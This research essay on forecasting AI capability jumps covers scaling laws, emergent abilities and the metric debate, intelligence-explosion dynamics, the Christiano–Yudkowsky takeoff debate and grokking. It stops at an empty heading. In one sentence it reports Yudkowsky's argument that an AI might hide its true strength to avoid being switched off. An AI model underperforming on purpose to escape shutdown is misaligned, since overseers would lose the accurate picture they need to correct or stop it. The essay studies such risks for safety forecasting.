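# Can AI researchers foresee sudden capability gains and recognise runaway progress?

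## What counts as a sudden gain and what counts as runaway progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable year after year, and researchers try to predict what the next ones will be able to do. Two kinds of event would upset those predictions. A sudden capability gain occurs when a new system is far more capable than the earlier trend suggested. In runaway progress, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work, so progress keeps speeding up. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress would happen within months or less.

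*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% thought there was at least an even chance that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years.

Safety work depends on advance warning. Developers test a system and try to fix what goes wrong before they build a stronger one, and governments learn in a similar way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. He also thinks a faster loop would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them.

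### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

A modern AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model predicts its data with less error. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. Better algorithms reach the same result with less arithmetic, so forecasters often use "effective compute", which Tom Davidson defines in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as a measure that combines compute with the quality of the algorithms.

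A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. The simplest version is a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b = 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Fuller versions of the formula add terms for data and parameters, and a floor below which the error cannot fall. As long as the formula holds, a developer can fit it to small models and estimate the error of a far larger one before training it.

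The formula does not predict which tasks the larger model will manage. To find out, researchers run the finished model on benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, and record the share it solves. These scores can rise quickly. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 2% to 25% in the three months between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. It is harder to say whether mathematical ability rose as much, because a score cannot go below 0 or above 100%. A model that improves steadily may score near 0 for a long time, then rise quickly through the middle of the range and level off once it has solved nearly everything. There is also no agreed definition of intelligence against which to check the scores, a problem that Ord raises for any attempt to model an intelligence explosion. Researchers have tried other measures, including the length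 of task a model can finish (its time horizon) and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

### A jump, measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know how often technologies of any kind leap ahead, so it needed a measure that would work for both bridges and explosives. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

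For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. Suppose a capability measure doubles every year, and a new model scores eight times as high as the model released a year earlier. That is three doublings, or three years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is two years.

AI Impacts records jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. The ten-year threshold suits slowly improving technologies such as ships better than it suits AI. If a measure doubles every six months, a system would have to be about a million times above the trend to count as a ten-year jump. A one-year jump would not be recorded, even though it might leave a safety team badly unprepared.

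The list is still informative about technology in general. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend in a "robust" way, meaning that a researcher judged the new point a clear departure from an established trend. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share that did (12 of the 38) is something like an upper bound for technology in general. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive, but showed no clear advance in explosive power for the money. The two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the image-recognition contest that the program AlexNet won in 2012, contained no jump of ten years, though the AlexNet comparison rests on only two years of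 earlier results.

How sudden a gain appears depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to past progress. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes are assumed to have been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead when measured against a curve that was already accelerating.

A discontinuity is a sharp departure from a trend. It can happen without surprising the people following the trend, and they can be surprised without one. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message 2,085 years ahead of the trend. Newspaper readers can't have been very surprised, though, because crews had been trying to lay such a cable since the previous year. A point far from a trend line also gives little reason for surprise if the earlier data were so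 sparse or noisy that several lines would have fitted them.

The reverse case is more awkward for AI. If a technology stands still for a hundred years and then makes a hundred years' worth of progress at once, AI Impacts doesn't count this as a discontinuity, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. People who had grown used to the standstill would still be astonished. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, but the rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes society completely.

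### Growth whose rate rises

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Its growth can be very fast, but anyone who knows the doubling time can extrapolate it. In runaway growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

For centuries, world economic output doubled faster and faster. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling took, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next one took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer. Growth stopped accelerating after doing so for most of two thousand years, so a few successively shorter doublings in AI progress would not prove that the trend will continue.

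In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect such acceleration from AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord, who quotes the passage, spells out what Good left implicit, that the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better designer than the one before.

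The argument gives a reason to expect further improvement but doesn't establish how big each improvement will be or how long it will take. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the loop fades out. Modellers express the balance between these two rates as a single number, r.

Ord retells a 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which the loop does run away. AI systems that do research double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the speed is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; something would stop the process first.

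In a gentler kind of acceleration, successive doublings might take 2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½, then ⅖. This growth also eventually outruns every exponential, but the doubling times add up without limit, so the curve never goes vertical. Ord argues that explosive growth without a vertical endpoint is the default for AI, because each trip round the loop takes some time, and that time is unlikely to shrink to zero. Runaway progress is hard to recognise early because these schedules start out alike. A steady two-year doubling, Solomonoff's schedule and the gentler one are identical for the first two years, and the two accelerating schedules remain identical through the third year.

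### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the missing fire alarm

Researchers have argued for years about what takeoff, the transition to very powerful AI, would look like from the inside. In a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano proposed a test that outsiders could apply. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicted that it would double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year.

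People call this the "slow" view, which is misleading. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* likens it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. In Davidson's own model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress is competition. Whoever can build a very useful system this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and since that one would also have been worth a lot of money, somebody will have built it. The same applies to the loop in Good's argument, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano thinks most past technologies improved this way, and that if AI does too, governments and companies will see strange things happening well before the most dangerous systems exist. Alexander reports that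 Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the change to be abrupt. He accepts that some quantity will turn out to have risen smoothly, but doubts that smooth progress in technology produces smooth effects on the world. For example, an engineer might call two nuclear piles nearly the same design if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average in one and 1.001 in the other. In the first pile, a chain reaction dies out after about a thousand fissions, while in the second it can keep growing until something stops it.

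Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. As Alexander summarises the case, the number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it missed a large improvement that was easy to make. He argues that AI companies are looking for such improvements and would find them early. Alexander found this reply good enough to stop giving the analogy much weight, and that seems right.

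The argument from speed does not depend on the comparison with apes. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to work at the pace of human engineers. Christiano again answers that weaker accelerations would come first. Yudkowsky doubts that they would be visible. Regulation may keep moderately capable AI out of the economy, so that the four-year doubling of output never happens, and an AI would have a motive to appear weaker than it is if it expected humans to switch it off once they knew its strength.

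Historical evidence doesn't settle which view is right. AI Impacts found ten robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but many of the other trends it examined were smooth. The disagreement is about whether the skills that AI research requires are already valuable when only partly developed, as Christiano supposes, or whether some of them do very little until they are complete.

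Even if the evidence existed, people might not act on it together, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay about fire alarms. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people look to each other to see whether alarm is acceptable, and that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

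He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of work, will have no such alarm. One reason is that the first impressive feats tend to be those that turn out easier than anybody thought, so a sceptic can always say that the task never required much intelligence. Another is that experts judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it in 1903.

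Events so far support Yudkowsky on this point. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI systems have now managed all of them, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is imminent. His thesis is about general agreement, though, and a team with good measurements could know that progress was speeding up before everyone else agreed.

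Researchers who want to guard against both kinds of event therefore have three tasks. The first is to forecast a jump or an acceleration from scaling laws, trend lines or expert judgement. The second is to recognise it while there is still time to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers could easily cross the threshold of self-improvement without realising it. The third is to look for a method that would remove the danger completely even if nobody predicted or noticed the event.

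## Emergent abilities: do language models gain skills without warning?

A scaling law can forecast a language model's prediction error, but developers and safety researchers also want to know what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Google, concluded that many skills could not be predicted. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test score against model size, the score stays flat at the level of random guessing for a long stretch, then rises sharply. Someone who had seen only the flat stretch would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

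Many reported examples of emergent abilities come from few-shot prompting, in which a researcher shows a model a few solved problems and then asks it a new one, without further training. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar improvement only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law and history, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did substantially better.

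Experts could also misinterpret a lack of improvement as models grow. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without that change but with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM scored above chance.

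To find out how common such jumps were, two of the authors sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models. They judged that 25 tasks emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 with PaLM, just under a third in total. On 58 tasks the score rose smoothly with size, on 45 no model beat chance, and the other 40 fitted none of these groups. The authors admit that "near-random" has no precise boundary, so the count depends partly on their judgement. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples, yet a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent. Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, adds 51 MMLU subjects, seven other tests and twelve prompting techniques that help only models above a certain size.

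The model size at which an ability appears can change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM was trained with less compute than either. Better training data may be part of the reason. To predict when an ability will appear, forecasters therefore have to anticipate improvements in data and technique as well as growth in size.

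### The metric argument

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the sudden gains. Many tests give credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, so partial progress doesn't raise the score. When they examined six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave more probability to the right answer even while scoring near chance.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this suspicion into an alternative explanation. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric makes this improvement look sudden.

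Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
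| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Going from five correct tokens to eight adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, but the next one and a half tokens add almost 50. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and will then seem to have no ability.

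In the paper, p itself comes from a scaling law. The error per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N, which gives

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is then p^L. Nothing in the formula jumps, but for long answers the curve looks much like the published graphs of emergent abilities. Real errors are not independent of each other, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the match is only approximate.

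"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in skill come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, the skill seemed to arrive suddenly when answers were four or five digits long. The paper then rescored the same outputs by counting the token changes needed to correct each answer, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match.

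"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench jumps on Wei's list appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the right option and none otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most tasks use those two metrics anyway, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. More convincingly, the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared when the same tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

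The researchers could also produce apparent jumps by changing how they measured performance. As they enlarged a small network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, its average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted only the pictures it rebuilt to within a chosen margin of error, the network seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They also warn that, with more than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families to search through, some apparent jumps will turn up by chance.

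A metric can create a jump, and very probably did for GPT-3's arithmetic, but this doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had tried metrics with partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks and still saw a sharp rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, using a continuous measure of probability, and again found that performance stayed flat and then rose. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

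The jumps could also be real. One explanation, which Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, is that language consists of many separate small skills and that a larger network has room to learn more of them. The network would then fail at a task that needs several of these skills until it had learned the last one.

### Why a smooth score is not yet a forecast

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to the sceptics, Wei pointed out that people want exactly the right answer for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be of little use.

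The same goes for many dangerous abilities. For example, a ten-step cyberattack might fail if any one step fails. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in nine attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed more than half the time. The defenders would experience a jump, even if some other measure would have risen smoothly. The smooth measure could serve as a warning if somebody had chosen it beforehand and knew what value to watch for.

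In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach who measures height can anticipate success. But for many real tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows how to divide the work into measurable parts until the task has been solved. Barak concludes that a developer could predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

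Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" because the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

Critics of emergence also suspected that the graphs made the rise look abrupt, because they usually show model size on a logarithmic scale and include few models. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Wei accepted that adding a single parameter would not take a model from 50% to 90%, so the curve might well look continuous with enough models. Forecasting would still be difficult, because the flat part of the curve doesn't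 show where the rise will begin.

### How far ahead forecasts have worked

The best-known successful forecast came from OpenAI, whose *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions about a model still in training. Shortly after the run started, staff made a highly accurate prediction of the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, using other models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute as that model.

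The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a solution either works or doesn't. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

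The metric argument helps to explain why this worked. If exact success has probability p^L, its logarithm is L times the logarithm of p. When the error per token follows a power law, the logarithm of the pass rate does too, with its sign reversed. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form:

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. A sudden-looking rise in the pass rate becomes a regular curve that a forecaster can extend.

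This method can't use a pass rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI had to draw many attempts from each small model to measure very low pass rates, and it kept only problems that every one of those models solved at least once. The thousandfold lead therefore applies to tasks that weak models could already do occasionally. It doesn't extend to abilities the small models showed no sign of, or to the 15 hardest problems, which are closer to what a safety team would want to know about.

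The same report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a past bet was sensible given the odds at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gives this as an example of capabilities that remain hard to predict. Wei doubts that any change of metric would make such a reversal look smooth.

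Snell and colleagues tackled the harder problem of forecasting an ability when every available model still performs at chance. Their method uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a lower level of overall ability than models that only see a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples lowered that level further.

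They describe the point where success begins with a simple bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, meaning its error at predicting text. As long as L is above the threshold E, the score stays at the base level B; once the loss falls below E, the score rises with slope A. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, D, and fitted a second curve for how the threshold moves:

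E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

In this formula, k, α and C are constants to fit. They then extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a future model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

To check the method, the researchers fitted it to saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter open model and compared the forecasts with what the 7-billion and 13-billion versions had done. On all four tests, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the most advanced of the small models, a few at a time, to see how early the forecast would have worked. They could predict emergence 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 times for CoLA (grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast failed, probably because of noise, even though an earlier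 and a later one succeeded.

A fourfold lead is short, because each larger PaLM model used about eight or nine times the compute of the previous one, so a forecast made from one model would not have reached the next. Snell and colleagues accept that their results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold lead and that high-stakes decisions may need more notice.

They also tested their method on APPS, a harder programming test. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. Their method also needs training examples of the ability being predicted, and they warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

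### Why individual tests are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to predict, even though the test lists every possible answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step of the scoring to find where predictability is lost. First, the model assigns a probability to the right answer out of everything it could write next. The test then rescales the probabilities of the listed options alone so that they add up to one. Finally, it marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

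On a set of school science questions, the correlation between training compute and the result for each question was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first stage. After the rescaling, only 40% had a correlation that high, and the final marking weakened the correlation further. The same pattern appeared across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The rescaling makes scores harder to predict because it makes them depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong option 2%, with the rest going to answers that aren't listed. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The right option's probability has doubled, yet the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher must also predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and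 colleagues think this may be possible.

The result also weakens one part of the mirage argument. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo removed LaMDA's jumps by switching to the Brier score. A year later, they and new co-authors found that the Brier score did not restore the lost link with compute. Changing the metric can therefore remove a jump and still leave the result for a given question hard to predict.

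A broader check suggests that irregular results are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to show that a model's loss can predict its performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, was noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

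Small experimental choices could change the results. The text researchers used to measure the loss sometimes affected which of two training datasets looked better for a given task. Lourie and colleagues found different trends in three of the ten tasks that two research teams had both used. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. On another test, BoolQ, one team seemed to find no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

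The 39% comes from one team's models and setup, so it may not apply to frontier models. Lourie and colleagues also leave open whether better methods could make such forecasts reliable. Average scores are easier to forecast, and Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tests. Forecasting an average helps a company decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but a safety team often worries about one particular ability.

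*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a newer forecasting method that does not require researchers to choose a formula. A neural network learns from the records of many open models how scores tend to develop, then predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and detailed information about its losses. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. This improves ordinary forecasting, but a low average error does not rule out rare large misses, and a large miss on a single dangerous ability could matter more than all the small ones.

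### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These forecasts mostly start from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from this stage, and that further training from human feedback did not improve its average performance on multiple-choice questions.

Developers have since put much more work into improving models after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem, and they let models reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the models behind the rapid rise on FrontierMath, use both methods. A formula that contains only pretraining compute does not account for either change, and two models with the same pretraining loss may now differ greatly in what they can do.

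Earlier results had already hinted at how much new methods can reduce the model size needed for an ability. When researchers first fine-tuned models to follow written instructions, this seemed to help only those with 68 billion parameters or more. Another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Then, as Wei and colleagues recount, OpenAI combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

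Prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step also improved their results only once they reached about 100 billion parameters. Small models did worse than when they answered directly, and Wei's explanation is that they got confused by their own reasoning. A developer who tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it made models perform worse.

By the ten-token arithmetic, if reinforcement learning raises a model's reliability on each step from 0.80 to 0.95, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60% with no change in pretraining. More computing at run time can have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right half the time completes all ten steps in about one of every thousand attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts and a reliable way to check the results, as is often possible with computer code, its chance of at least one success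 is about 62%. A forecast of what a model can do would therefore have to state how much its users will spend on running it.

Later training also affects the data that forecasters use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work which found that scores look more predictable once models have trained on the test tasks or similar ones. That work also found that this training mixes the effect of compute with the effect of a model's date. If newer models have had more training on a test's tasks, part of the trend reflects that training and may not carry over to abilities that models haven't been trained on.

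### Warning signs inside a training run

A model can also gain an ability suddenly during its own training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on simple skills, such as copying a string of text, across training runs with different random starting values. The skills appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times. Larger models acquired them earlier and in more of the runs.

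The model gained each skill when it learned certain patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. When the researchers copied these patterns into an earlier version of the model, the skill could appear there too, which is good evidence that the patterns were what the earlier version had lacked. If larger models behave the same way, a forecast based on size and data can at best give the odds that a particular training run will produce an ability by a certain point.

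Monitoring the training run may work better. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Induction depends on a simpler component that lets the model look back from each token to the one before it. The time at which this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

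Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. In ten runs where the models could not acquire induction, the component still formed and the rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

This is a real forecast of a sudden gain, though in very small models and for a skill researchers already understood. Howe knew which component to watch because others had worked out how induction works after seeing it appear. A company worried about an ability no model has yet shown doesn't know which component to watch.

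## Grokking: a sudden jump with gradual change underneath

Of the sudden gains that researchers have studied by looking inside a network, they have most completely explained one in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. This skill is simpler than induction. The gain is an example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, seems to have learned nothing general, and much later starts to solve examples it has never seen.

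In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, counting returns to zero after 96, so 90 + 10 makes 3. The network had about 400,000 parameters, trained on half of the table, and received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little ability before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become as accurate. Its error on that half was rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone who checked at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and was getting worse on the rest of the table.

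The timing of the jump also depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, a network trained on 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data the researchers removed. With much more data, the delay largely disappeared.

### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) investigates what such a network does before it generalises. Mechanistic interpretability means studying a network's parameters and internal signals to work out what computation it performs. The network in the paper added two numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

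The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It first turns each number, a, into an angle, w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine. Then it combines the two inputs with a school trigonometry formula:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The sine has a matching formula. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

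Angles on a circle wrap around just as numbers do modulo 113. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes 63.7. These add up to 382.3 degrees, which is a full circle plus 22.3 degrees. That is the angle for 7, which is also the value of 100 + 20 modulo 113.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network added up the scores from five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call its key frequencies. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals about 1.4.

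Nobody had programmed this method, so Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depended on it. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the output made the network's errors much worse, while deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced its loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the method, and few neural network behaviours have been explained this completely.

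### What changed before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for its parts at earlier stages of training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while an ability forms.

Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its output. It measures how well the unfinished rotation method works without help or interference from memorised answers. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples after the researchers remove the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread across all frequencies, so removing the key ones has little effect on a network that relies on memory. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on rotation instead.

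| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general method while its results on both seen and unseen pairs stayed flat. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks every parameter towards zero. Rotation achieves the same training error as memorisation with smaller parameters, so once rotation works, weight decay removes the memorised part. In this setup, the network never grokked without weight decay or some other technique that discourages overfitting.

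Changing the metric removed many of the jumps in the emergence debate, but it would not have removed this one. Loss on unseen pairs is a continuous measure, and it also dropped suddenly. Researchers found a smooth curve only when they measured what was happening inside the network.

Nobody could have used these curves as a warning, however, because calculating them requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. Knowing the algorithm from an earlier run would not have revealed these frequencies, because five networks that learned addition modulo 109 each used a different set. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the network's parameters were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones matter. That measure rose slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup, when the jump was already under way.

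Even with a perfect progress measure, researchers could predict a jump only if they knew the value at which it occurs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell from their curves when the jump will come. With a great deal of manual work, they used their measures to explain a jump that had already happened on a single task.

### Induction heads

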